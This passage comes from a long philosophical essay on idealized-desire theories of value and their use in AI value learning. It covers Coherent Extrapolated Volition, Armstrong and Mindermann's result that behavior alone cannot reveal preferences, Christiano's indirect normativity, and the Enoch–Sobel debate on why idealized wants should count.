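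Sobel also denies that reasons depend on convergence. Smith argued that without convergence, my reasons would depend on desires I happen to have, and that anything so arbitrary can't justify what I do. Sobel answers that liking chocolate ice cream better than vanilla is enough to give him a reason to choose chocolate. He finds it hard to believe that he would have no reason to avoid pain if some other rational agent wanted something different.

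Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that it has ended disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's. Sobel replies that much of this agreement came about for the wrong reasons. People relied on false beliefs and bad logic, addressed others who were in no position to object, and often appealed to religious authority. Many shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing, so argument may only have shown them that they already agreed. Smith would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning.

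CEV can survive most of this criticism because it needs less agreement than Smith does. Smith's claim covers every possible rational agent, so, as Sobel remarks, we couldn't make ourselves right "by killing dissenters". CEV draws only on actual human beings, and they need to agree only about some things, such as not being turned into paperclips. But Sobel's doubts about the historical evidence apply to CEV too. If people reached agreement in the past because some of them couldn't object, an AI that extrapolates people growing up together might reproduce such agreement and count it as coherence.

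### Why human wishes might cohere

Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would reduce disagreement. It would correct the factual mistakes and poor reasoning behind some disagreements. Others come from impulses that would matter less to the people we wish we were, or from desires that we wouldn't want our volition to include. He also thought that love adds up across people in a way that hatred doesn't. The wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out because they want opposite things, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King reinforce each other because both men loved everyone.

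The contrast between love and hatred is only partial. Hatred also adds up when many people hate the same small group, which has often happened. And most love, unlike Gandhi's, is for particular people. Two mothers who each want the only dose of a medicine for their own child are in conflict because of love, and neither has made a mistake that more information would correct. A superintelligence might be able to end the conflict by providing enough medicine for both children. Abundance of this kind would remove many disagreements without changing what anyone wants, but it wouldn't resolve conflicts between ideals about how other people should live.

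*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum essay, doubts that even one person has a fixed set of values for extrapolation to find. In its example, a hunter-gatherer wants to kill many animals and become chief. With a different upbringing, the same man might have become a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about abstract problems. The essay argues that neither set of values is what he really wants, and that learning changes our ultimate goals as well as helping us reach them.

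A commenter answered, much as Railton would, that we should ask the mathematician what the hunter should want. That doesn't tell us which of the hunter's possible future selves should advise him. Another commenter replied that if values depend on circumstances, we can ask what general principles a person would want to follow across all circumstances. This dependence makes the question harder, but it doesn't show that there is no answer.

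Another commenter suggested that humans could easily design a paradise for dogs. We might remove their urge to dominate one another, though no dog had asked for this, and they probably wouldn't complain afterwards. The commenter suspected that humans would also be permanently content in countless futures, and saw no reason to think that our volitions would converge on one of them. Someone else warned against confusing a future that people wouldn't complain about with one that they would willingly choose. An AI that can reshape its users' desires could keep them from complaining about almost any future.

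CEV doesn't require everyone to choose the same future. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want it to provide something like emergency first aid and leave the rest to them. An AI that prevented extinction and cured diseases would be compatible with many futures. But it would still have to settle some questions that divide people, such as whether parents may refuse a cure for their children.

Arbital suggests that people can agree on the procedure even while they disagree about what it should recommend. Its example is two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would want an AI programmed with the other's figure or with one halfway between, but they could agree to give the AI good rules for weighing evidence and let it find the answer. The comparison is weaker for values, because an electron has a mass whatever the scientists think, while extrapolated people may have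 no common answer to find. Arbital also notes that agreeing on the procedure is easier before anyone knows the result. Someone who already suspects that he belongs to Yudkowsky's 20% has less reason to accept the procedure.

If the AI finds no coherence at all, Yudkowsky wanted it to report that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. He allowed the programmers to try other plausible definitions of "want", for instance by extrapolating further or taking the steps in a different order, as long as they tried only a few and had a Last Judge check the result. Arbital adds that if people seem to have no coherent wish to avoid being turned into paperclips, the programmers have probably defined volition badly.

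That suspicion is reasonable for paperclips, where we already know roughly what people want. On questions where we don't, the programmers can't tell whether a new definition is better or only makes people appear to agree. Arbital warns against trying a dozen definitions for this reason. The one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

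## Separating values from beliefs in a real mind

An AI can't look for agreement among people's wishes until it knows what each person wants. Yudkowsky's procedure replaces a person's beliefs with the AI's and keeps his values. That is easy in the example of the glass, because we know that A wants water and doesn't know about the bleach. An AI that only sees A reach for the glass has to infer what he wants and what he believes. He may want water and falsely believe that the glass is safe to drink, or he may know about the bleach and want to die. In the second case, correcting his beliefs won't change what he does.

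The AI could keep watching A. If A refuses every other glass that he knows contains bleach, a false belief is the more likely explanation. But this inference assumes that A tends to act in ways that get him what he wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without some assumption of this kind, no amount of behavior reveals a person's goals.

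### Three accounts of one choice

They study inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research that tries to infer goals from behavior. They describe a person by two components. A reward function, R, scores every action he could take in every situation. A planner, p, turns those scores into a policy, π, a complete list of what he does in each situation, so p(R) = π. The planner covers everything between his goals and his actions, including his reasoning, biases and false beliefs. The AI already knows π exactly, so it has nothing left to learn by watching him, but it still has to find p and R.

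Suppose A has a glass of water and a glass of bleach in front of him, can read the labels, and takes the water. At least three explanations fit his choice.

| Account of A | Score for water | Score for bleach | How A chooses | What A takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner with goal R | 1 | −1 | Takes the highest score | Water |
| Perfectly perverse planner with goal −R | −1 | 1 | Takes the lowest score | Water |
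| Fixed habit and no goal | 0 | 0 | Takes water whatever the scores | Water |

An AI whose job was to give A what he values would give him water on the first account and bleach on the second. On the third account, it wouldn't matter what the AI gave him.

Observing more of A's behavior doesn't help us identify his values. The perverse planner has the opposite values and picks the option that scores worst by them, so he acts like the perfect planner in every situation. A fixed habit can also match any behavior, however complicated, since it is just a list of everything A would ever do. Someone who follows such a habit ignores his goals, so we can attribute any goals to him without changing what he does. Asking A what he wants doesn't help either, because his answer is more behavior. For example, a perfectly perverse man who valued bleach would tell us that he wanted water.

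The AI can't eliminate the risk of a bad result by hedging. Armstrong and Mindermann measure its failure by regret, the difference between the best result it could have achieved for the person and the result it did achieve. Handing A the wrong glass gives a regret of 1 − (−1) = 2. If the AI always hands him water, its regret is 0 if his goal is R and 2 if his goal is −R. If it tosses a coin to choose the glass, its regret is 1 on average in both cases, and no other policy has a smaller worst case. A theorem they take from earlier work by Tom Everitt and others generalizes this result. It shows that whatever the AI does, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible for some possible goal.

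### Why simplicity does not break the tie

Most of us would dismiss the perverse planner as a needlessly complicated explanation. Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of both the planner and the goal.

By this measure the perverse planner is hardly more complicated than a realistic one. We can take any account of A, however realistic, and put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the goal. The new account predicts the same behavior, and its program is only a few characters longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a realistic account of A from one that gives him the opposite goals.

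The habit account is probably simpler than a realistic one. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything A does is a million characters long. Any account that predicts his behavior has to contain that information, so it can't be much shorter. The habit account contains that information and almost nothing else. So does an account on which A is a perfect planner whose only goal is to do whatever he does. On that account, he wanted to drink bleach even when he drank it by mistake. A realistic account also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes, and that might take another ten thousand characters.

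Armstrong and Mindermann prove the point about the minus sign for any reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of A had the shortest description, but they would have to know that account first. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a realistic account is more complex, and they support this with evidence from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to state how much such numbers influence them, and why the effect on what they would pay seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may change their minds after hearing an argument. It would be surprising if a short rule could account for all this.

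Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the habit account among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complicated excludes all three accounts in the table, but it still allows an account in which A acts out of habit in half of all situations and plans perfectly in the other half. A makes no mistakes under that account either.

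### Assumptions that do break it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply, about which goals people are likely to have or what counts as roughly rational behavior. The most common one in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are rational apart from random errors, and are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them. This assumption rules out both the perverse planner and the fixed habit, but it treats a repeated mistake as a preference. If Ahmed leaves for his train half an hour too early every evening, the AI will conclude that he likes to wait at the station.

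Some researchers have instead told the AI to look for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and to estimate them together with the person's goals. That works only for the biases the researchers have thought of. An AI could also rely on what people say about their own mistakes and one another's. People make these judgments all the time, and they agree often enough that Armstrong and Mindermann think humans must share normative assumptions.

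Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one very unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems so confident. These explanations give Alice opposite goals and opposite beliefs, but she would call under either one. If the AI replaces her beliefs with its own knowledge that Bob has a weak hand, it will advise her to call if she wants money and to fold if she wants to flatter him. Perhaps it could look inside her head to find out which she wants.

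If Alice were a computer program, we might find a line that estimates her chance of winning from her cards and calls if it is above one half. In a different program, the line might estimate the chance from Bob's behavior and call if it is *below* one half. Reading the line would tell us what she believes and wants, provided that the number really represents her chance of winning and isn't just named that way, and neurons don't even have names. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* presents a proposal of this kind, in which an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of a brain attributes beliefs and values to it. The AI would still need a rule for which brain states count as beliefs. That rule is another assumption, though it would be applied to far more evidence than a rule that uses only behavior.

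Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, explains why so much depends on these assumptions. If we only want a machine to drive as well as an expert, an accurate model of the expert is enough. But A drinks the bleach, and an accurate model of him would reproduce that mistake. To do better than A, the AI needs a model of his mistakes to determine which parts of his behavior to keep, so Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought". Making a model of A's behavior more accurate, which is the usual way to improve a model, doesn't separate the good part of his decisions from the bad. Christiano thought that progress in cognitive science might show how to separate them, but was more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined."

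### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Some economists already suspect that a person's true preferences can't be separated from their errors in reasoning. Economists traditionally measured people's welfare by how well they satisfied their preferences, which they inferred from people's choices. Then psychologists found that choices can depend on things that hardly seem to matter. Many behavioral economists treated such choices as mistakes and tried to reconstruct what the person would have preferred if he had reasoned correctly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain the shell's errors, but nobody explains how the agent inside thinks or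 where its preferences come from.

In their examples, we can see that something is wrong but can't say what would be right. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it, and asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or the money, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. The usual explanation is loss aversion, since only the sellers had a mug to lose. Yudkowsky's advice to evaluate outcomes instead of gains and losses would require each student to settle on a single value for the mug, but it wouldn't determine whether that value should be $7.12, $3.12 or something in between.

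Better reasoning doesn't settle what a person values. Suppose someone can have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain money. But when the choice is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million, many of the same people choose the chance of $2.5 million. The only difference is that the first choice adds an 89% chance of $500,000 to both options. Standard decision theory requires people to ignore what is common to both options, so they have to change one of their choices, but the theory doesn't determine which. A+, whose reasoning is faultless, could become consistent by changing either one.

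Another experiment illustrates a problem with the vivid imagination that Railton also gives A+. Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than those who chose after lunch, even if the snack would arrive at the same time of day. They all knew what apples and Mars bars taste like, but hunger made it easier to imagine being hungry. A+ would have to vividly imagine both the hunger and how he will feel about his weight afterwards, and there is no neutral state of appetite from which he could compare them.

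Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When companies sell identical energy under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest, and we can safely assume that they would rather pay less. The ranking of tariffs by price doesn't depend on how anyone perceives them. A's mistake about the bleach is almost as clear. But an AI that corrects the wishes of all humanity will face many choices that are more like the mug.

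Defenders of preference purification have answered that they don't need an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in *On the Econ within* (2016), their reply to Hausman, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that we can explain purification by structural rationality (roughly, how a person's attitudes fit together) instead of by a process of correct reasoning. We can then ask which coherent preferences would suit A without supposing that he already has them inside him.

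Railton can say the same about A+, whom he describes as a transformed A, not as someone already inside A. This is a good answer to the charge of inventing an inner agent, but it doesn't settle the price of the mug, since either $3.12 or $7.12 could fit into an equally coherent set of preferences. Railton could treat the two prices as a tie, which does no harm when the choice is about a mug. Ties would be more serious if they were common in the large choices for which we wanted an ideal advisor.

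### Letting the person do the correcting

A different approach is to stop trying to extract A's values and let A work them out himself. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, defines a goal in this way. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's name for telling an AI how to find out what it should value instead of giving it a list of values. Christiano's version, which he summarized on the forum page *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, goes roughly like this:

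1. Record a great deal of data about one person's brain, and define H as a mathematical model that explains the data.
2. Define an imaginary environment in which H can use a computer with no limits on its speed or memory.
3. Let H think there for as long as it takes, with whatever help it can create, and finally write down a standard, U, for judging outcomes.
4. Give the AI the goal of doing as well as possible by U.

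The AI doesn't have to carry out this process. We can define the number of primes below some enormous limit without being able to count them, and still know a good deal about that number. Similarly, the AI could be confident that torture is bad according to U long before it could say exactly what U was.

This approach avoids dividing A's mind into beliefs and values. The perfect planner, the perverse planner and the creature of habit behave identically in every situation, including the imaginary one, so the AI can predict what H would write without deciding which description is correct. Nobody has to list A's biases or put a price on the mug. H can spend a thousand years studying his biases if he wants to correct them.

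The approach still assumes that what H finally writes is the right thing to act on. If A were perfectly perverse, H would think for a thousand years and then write down the opposite of what he valued. Christiano can exclude this by stipulating that A's values are whatever H writes, but that is also a normative assumption. This assumption is more modest than assuming that A is rational from day to day, because it concerns only his most careful judgment. It also makes the quality of the reflection much more important.

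Readers of the proposal found many ways for the reflection to go wrong. One imagined spending a hundred years alone in a box and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would first create a pleasant place to work and some colleagues. Another reader thought that this person might then become so comfortable that he never got around to the question. Christiano pointed out that H would soon realize he was in a hypothetical situation and might change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If H has selfish wishes, he might also write a standard that favors himself over the living A. To prevent this kind of mistake, Railton asked A+ what he wanted for A, and H would need a similar instruction.

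Someone also has to set up the process, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post, lists choices that could each change the result: whose brain to model, at what age to start, what environment to provide and how long to let the process run. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but thinks that our capacity for suffering is part of what makes us care about others, which is a reason to keep it in. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects more broadly that Christiano hands the whole problem to simulated people. Its author would rather discover how humans make decisions and then idealize that procedure by the procedure's own criteria. But that requires identifying the procedure in a real brain, which Christiano was trying to avoid.

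A precise definition can also be useless to the AI. One participant in the forum discussion imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover the original. An unlimited search could still recover the data, so the definition would specify the same H and U. But an AI of limited power could no longer infer even that U condemns torture. Whether it could infer this from the original data depends on how well it can understand a brain. Christiano offered the proposal as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

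Christiano later tried a version with shorter periods of thought. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, a person has a few days to answer a question and can consult an oracle, J, about any other question. J's answers count as the person's considered judgment if they match the answers the person would give after consulting J. Christiano shows that at least one such J always exists, if J may answer at random, but there may be several. If the person wonders whether to go to sea, asks J, and repeats its answer, J passes the test whether it says yes or no. Christiano hopes that careful people would break their questions into smaller ones and check their reasoning, but he admits that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction.

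### Predicting what people would want if informed

These proposals all need an AI that can predict people, and researchers have been testing how well language models do this. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used seven models to forecast six national elections, with more than 24 million combinations of models, voter descriptions and prompts. They examined each model's answers and also which parties its internal representations favored. Using the internal representations sometimes improved the forecasts, depending on the party, country and model.

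These forecasts are meant to predict how people actually vote, even when they are mistaken. If a voter supports a party because he misunderstands its tax policy, a good forecast predicts that he will vote for it. Correctly predicting how he would vote if he understood the policy would count as a failure.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) comes a little closer to reflection. In two experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on films, a model inferred each person's preferences from choices between pairs of options. In one condition, it then described its top three inferences in plain language, and the person could affirm or remove each one. Participants later compared the profiles that different models had produced, and rated predictions about a choice on which the models disagreed. Removing an inference is similar to what Fred can do under Yudkowsky's clause, which lets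 him exclude desires from his own volition. But a participant who affirms a description of his taste in films is endorsing a preference he has now, without having learned anything new about the films.

A third experiment separates preferences from mistakes in language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both from a model's choices, then predicts choices left out of the estimate. Its predictions were better than those made by assuming the model acted perfectly on its intended preferences, or by estimating preferences alone. This is good evidence that a theory of mistakes improves prediction, but it can't be evidence against a perverse planner with the opposite preferences, because such a planner would make the same choices.

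To test a prediction about informed preferences directly, researchers would have to record the prediction, give people the information and see what they then chose. They would also need a comparison group, since people may change their minds just from being asked twice. This is feasible when people are choosing a film or a medical treatment with well-understood side effects. For the choice between the monastery and the sea, nobody can supply all the information, and accurate predictions about films would be weak evidence that predictions about this choice were accurate too.

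### Whether a simulated person is a person

Railton can give A+ any experiences his theory requires, because describing A+ doesn't create anyone. But an AI that has to work out what A+ would say might simulate A, and a simulation detailed enough to reproduce his grief at the death of a child may contain someone who is grieving. crazy88 and Muehlhauser add that if the members of their parliament are moral agents, we have responsibilities to them. If the parliament held a hundred versions of every living person, switching it off after the vote might be the worst crime in history.

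Philosophers dispute whether a computation can be conscious, and so whether a simulation of A could be. Someone who thinks that only living brains can feel anything has no reason to worry that the simulation is conscious. Anyone less certain faces a difficult choice. The features that make a simulation a reliable guide to A, such as reacting to everything as he would, are also reasons to suspect that it is someone like him. A cruder model is less likely to be conscious, but it is also more likely to be wrong in the hard cases we wanted it for.

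In the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, one participant answered that the AI only has to reason about the simulated person, without running the simulation. That is plausible for easy questions, since we don't have to make anyone drink bleach to know that A wouldn't want to. Another participant replied that running the simulation might be the only practical way to get an answer, and that the AI might use enormous resources doing so. Yudkowsky's suggestion of an abstract model has the same limit, because we don't know how much detail a model can leave out and still predict what someone would decide after centuries of thought.

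The simulated person could face the problem too. To create company for himself, H might search through simulated worlds until he found one like Earth, and some of those worlds would be full of suffering. One reader thought no moral person would do this. Another asked how to weigh simulated people against the rest of us. If they count equally and vastly outnumber us, an AI might neglect us for their sake, but the reader also disliked counting people for less just because they are in a machine.

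## Why the wants of an idealized self should count

Even if an AI could work out exactly what A+ wants for A, without simulating anyone who might suffer, A could ask why he should care. He isn't A+, and he has wants of his own. David Enoch argued in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that subjectivists can't give A a good answer. They hold that A's desires make things good for him, and Enoch thought this left them with no reason to correct those desires first.

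### Charging a watch

If we want to know the time, it makes sense to keep our watch charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a working watch is more likely to be right. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, a stopped watch would still be right, and charging it would change the time without making the watch more accurate.

An objectivist can treat A+ as a reliable indicator of what is good for A. If health is good for A regardless of what A wants, we can consult A+ because he is less likely than A to overlook it. A subjectivist can't say this, because on his theory there is no independent fact about A's good for A+ to detect.

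In *Ideal Decisions* (2005), Chappell asked a similar question about Railton. Does my idealized self's choice make a thing good for me, or does he choose it because it is already good for me? Chappell borrowed the question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Chappell thought it clear that the thing must already be good for me. The real reasons would then be whatever led my idealized self to choose it, and Chappell suspected that these came down to fulfilling my strongest actual desires.

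Railton could agree with part of this. He says Lonnie-Plus recommends clear liquids because of facts about Lonnie that already make them good for him. But Railton uses what Lonnie-Plus wants to identify those facts, so Enoch can still ask why Railton doesn't use what Lonnie himself wants.

### The justifications Enoch considers

Sobel reports that Enoch examined four ways to justify idealizing. One is the reason for charging the watch, which a subjectivist can't use.

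Another reason to idealize is that it gives the right answers. It implies that bleach is bad for A, while a theory that counts all his actual desires does not. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but thinks a theory needs more in its favor. A complete list of what is good and bad for A would also give the right answers, but it wouldn't explain them. If theorists idealize only because they dislike the results of counting actual desires, idealizing looks ad hoc.

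Sobel finds it odd to suspect these theorists of fixing the results. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, and someone who wanted to guarantee certain answers would be unlikely to choose a method whose answers are so hard to discover. This is a fair defense against the charge that the theorists checked every verdict in advance. But a few clear cases, such as the bleach, did persuade people to stop counting actual desires, and Enoch can say that those cases were the only reason people made the change.

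A subjectivist might instead appeal to what people ordinarily do. Lewis pointed out that when we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the desires we have afterwards. Enoch replies that we do this because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that some things are good independently of our desires, and that a clearer view helps us recognize them. For example, a man who visits a monastery before deciding whether to join probably thinks he is finding out whether the life would suit him. But the example doesn't settle the dispute, because a subjectivist also thinks the man is finding something out, namely how he will feel about the life.

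The remaining justification is to openly revise our concept of value, and Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't damage theories that do this. A subjectivist can admit that people ordinarily think of value as independent of their desires, say that they are wrong, and offer a revised concept that serves most of the same purposes. Physicists did something similar when they kept the word "atom" after discovering that atoms could be split. Enoch's concession is significant because Sobel counts Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton among those who offered their theories as revisions of this kind. But a revised concept still has to be worth adopting, and we would want to know why it should refer to what A would want with more information rather than, say, what he would want after a good night's sleep.

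### Wanting an option as it is

Sobel offers a justification that he thinks Enoch overlooked. He imagines a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She does want to marry him in an ordinary sense, but she is picturing a happy marriage and would get a miserable one. Sobel says that she really wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would get. If wanting something makes it good for us, it should matter whether that thing is what we want. A subjectivist therefore has a reason to favor desires that people form with an accurate picture of their options, without assuming that any option is good independently of desire.

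This reply accepts that correction makes sense only if there is an independent fact to get right. For Sobel, that fact is what the marriage would be like, which doesn't settle whether it would be good. His ice cream test works the same way, because each precaution helps the taster react to the ice cream itself. The tester can run the test double-blind, with no opinion about which flavor should win, and can improve it without supposing that one flavor is the taster's favorite regardless of what she likes.

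This is harder to apply to someone who doesn't know an option exists. The woman has a desire that we can compare with the real marriage, whereas a man who has never heard of pineapple has no desire for it. Any desire he formed after tasting it would be for pineapple as it is, but we still need a reason to let a desire he doesn't have determine what is good for him now.

The reply also supports requiring less than full information. To want the monastery as it is, A has to know about the silence and the early mornings, but not how many bricks are in the chapel. Sobel notes that Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, and Lewis only accurate imagination. Sobel thinks they required so little because someone can appreciate what an option would be like without knowing every truth.

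Requiring only accurate information about the options, instead of full information, would remove some of the strangest results. A can't learn what it would be like to spend his life counting blades of grass from facts about snails, so a desire to count grass that came from learning those facts would have no special authority. The same may be true of the person who becomes too disgusted to eat in company after picturing everyone's innards. He has learned something true about his friends, but he wouldn't normally think about their innards at dinner, so eating with them wouldn't normally disgust him.

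Sobel justifies idealization on the grounds that it helps A appreciate what each option would feel like, and he admits that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't do so. Requiring an accurate picture of only the options A faces helps when he is choosing between two ice creams. But if he is choosing between life as a monk and life as a sailor, an accurate picture of both may still be more than one mind can hold.

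Sobel mentions another argument for full information. Following Hume, a subjectivist could say that the role of reason is to discover what is true, and that desires are neither true nor false. The most reasonable desires would then be those that someone forms when they know everything, because reason can do nothing more for them. Sobel sets this argument aside because it doesn't seem to be what most subjectivists had in mind. It also assumes that we ought to follow the desires of a more rational person. Hallvard Lillehammer objected that subjectivists can't assume this without argument if they hope to explain such "oughts" in terms of desire.

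A comparison with color gives the subjectivist another way to resist Enoch. Even if being red is just a matter of looking red to people, we would still judge a tomato's color by how it looks in daylight and ignore how it looks under a green lamp. So we can discount some responses while holding that color depends on how people respond. But the comparison supports using normal conditions more than perfect ones. Blood looks mostly colorless through a powerful microscope, and nobody concludes that it isn't red. Someone who relies on this comparison should perhaps consult A when he is sober and has read the label, rather than A+.

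Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Their dispute also depends on a demand Railton makes, which each uses against the other.

### Whether A's good must engage him as he is

In "Facts and Values", Railton wrote that an account of a person's good should not be intolerably alienating. What is good for someone has to suit or engage him in some way. If a theorist said that opera was good for A, even though it would bore him however much he learned, A could reasonably feel that the theorist was talking about somebody else's good.

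Enoch thinks this demand favors actual desires. The thing in question must suit A as he is, and A+'s enthusiasm for opera doesn't make opera suit A. Enoch adds that if a theory of actual desires gave the right answers, no subjectivist would bother to idealize. He concludes that subjectivists start from actual desires and idealize only to correct the results.

Sobel replies that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. If he would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, then it already suits him, although he doesn't want it yet. Parents who tell a child "try it, you might like it" are appealing to the child's own tastes. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse the advice for fear that a new desire for noodles would be alien to them. But actual desires can be deeply alienating, as when someone hates his craving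 for alcohol and wishes it would disappear. Enoch thinks subjectivists should by default count every actual desire, including that craving. Sobel argues that Enoch's version of subjectivism therefore fails to provide the connection that was supposed to recommend it.

Sobel is right that information need not alienate anyone, but noodles and ice cream are small additions to a life that otherwise stays the same. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes how small additions lead to large ones. Getting a wrench does me no good if I want it only because I wrongly think it will do the job. A woman who wrongly thinks she is allergic to cats would be better off with one, and so would a lonely man who has never thought of getting a cat. Someone else would love opera, but only after some training, and another person would be happy as a comedian if he weren't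 so shy. Stopping at any step seems arbitrary, but if we keep going, we end up consulting someone who has tried out every education, personality and outlook available to the original person.

Noggle quotes Mark Johnston, who took part in the symposium with Smith and Lewis, as saying that a person could hear the ideal self's verdict and coherently reply, "So what?" Noggle traces the problem to a misleading comparison with belief. If there are ideal conditions for discovering the truth, we may expect there to be ideal conditions for desiring too. Truth is the same for everyone, so it does no harm if the ideal inquirer leaves his own point of view behind. But A's good belongs to A, and the further we move from his point of view, the less clear it is whose good we are describing.

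Noggle proposes counting corrected desires only if the person could have them without losing her integrity, by which he means the central concerns and commitments that make her who she is. He can imagine becoming a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi, but he couldn't recognize himself in either, so he denies that their desires determine what is good for him now. Yudkowsky's concept of distance also reduces the influence of selves the present person wouldn't understand, but does so gradually.

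The proposal explains why advice about restaurants seems harmless and a conversion doesn't. But some people's central concerns do them a great deal of harm. A woman may have built her life around the conviction that she deserves to suffer. If losing that conviction would make her a different person in Noggle's sense, then the desires she would have without it don't count. Noggle therefore can't use the fact that she would then want to be happy to show that she would be better off without it. She may have other concerns that her conviction frustrates, but then we would have to know which was more central, and people are often wrong about that.

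### Staying with actual desires

Perhaps we can correct mistakes without consulting anyone's hypothetical desires. As Sobel describes it, Donald Hubin's view counts only actual intrinsic desires. On this view, the woman's disappointment in her marriage is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. She wanted love and companionship, and thought that marrying her sweetheart would bring them. Murphy also relies on actual desires, and thinks we don't need informed desires to handle such cases.

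Enoch asked Hubin why only some of our desires should count. A fairly good answer is that counting instrumental desires separately would count the same benefit twice. If A wants to catch a bus only because he wants to get to the beach, catching it does nothing for him unless it takes him there. A subjectivist can therefore ignore instrumental desires without assuming that some ends are better than others.

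Noggle doubts that this avoids hypothetical desires. The lonely man wants companionship, and a cat would provide it, but he doesn't want a cat. Similarly, someone who wants to see Venus can be annoyed when you wake her to look at the morning star, because she doesn't know it is Venus. Noggle argues that to count the cat as good for the man, we have to say it would satisfy his desire under certain conditions, which raises the old question of which conditions to allow. If opera would satisfy my desire for good music once I had some training, does my desire already make opera good for me? And if I want a minor political career, would it benefit me to become a racist and rise through the Ku Klux Klan?

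These cases seem less damaging than Noggle supposes. The lonely man wants companionship, and a cat would give him that even if he didn't know beforehand that cats are good company, so we don't have to claim that he wants a cat. The woman's desire to see Venus is fulfilled when she sees it, even if she goes back to bed in a bad temper. Becoming a Klansman might give me a political career, but it would frustrate many of my other actual desires, such as my desire not to become a person like that. We can settle all three cases by appealing to actual desires. That works less well for someone who has no desire that music would fulfill but would come to love it for its own sake.

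In *Philosopher Spotlight*, Lin (2021) summarizes his 2019 article "Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize", which concludes that subjectivists need not restrict themselves to the attitudes a person would have if he were fully informed, fully rational or otherwise idealized. Lin himself rejects subjectivism, partly because nearly all existing subjectivist theories have implausible implications about the well-being of newborn babies. Idealizing is an especially awkward solution to this problem. A newborn who understood all her options would be so different from an actual newborn that it is unclear why her wants should determine what is good for the actual one.

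In another article, Lin explores the idea that future desires, as well as present ones, can give us reasons to act now. This could explain, without appealing to an ideal self, why someone should try pineapple, since he will want more once he has tasted it. But he will have that desire only if he tries it. Similarly, A may come to want a monk's life if he joins the monastery, or a sailor's if he goes to sea. The theory must therefore say which possible future desires give him reasons now. Lin proposes an answer and extends it to a similar problem for theories that idealize, so appealing to future desires does not easily avoid the problem of too many selves.

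Other subjectivists keep idealization but disagree about its purpose. Dale Dorsey argues that both its critics and its defenders have failed to notice that it can play very different roles in a theory. He thinks the central idea of subjectivism requires us to idealize people's favoring attitudes, though not in the way that most subjectivists do. Two of the tasks A+ has been performing do seem worth separating. One is correcting A's beliefs, as when A+ tells him what is in the glass. The other is working out what A cares about when his wants conflict, and he may need help with that even if he has no false beliefs. The debate continues, and Jurjako (2026) answers critics who ask why a subjectivist about reasons should prefer idealized desires to actual ones in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*.

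### Zhuang's three-way dilemma

Railton wanted a person's good to depend on natural facts rather than on anyone's opinion, and also to matter to that person. Zhuang argues that Railton can't have both. He asks how an observer could tell that David-Plus would want David to go to the music festival, and he objects to each possible answer.

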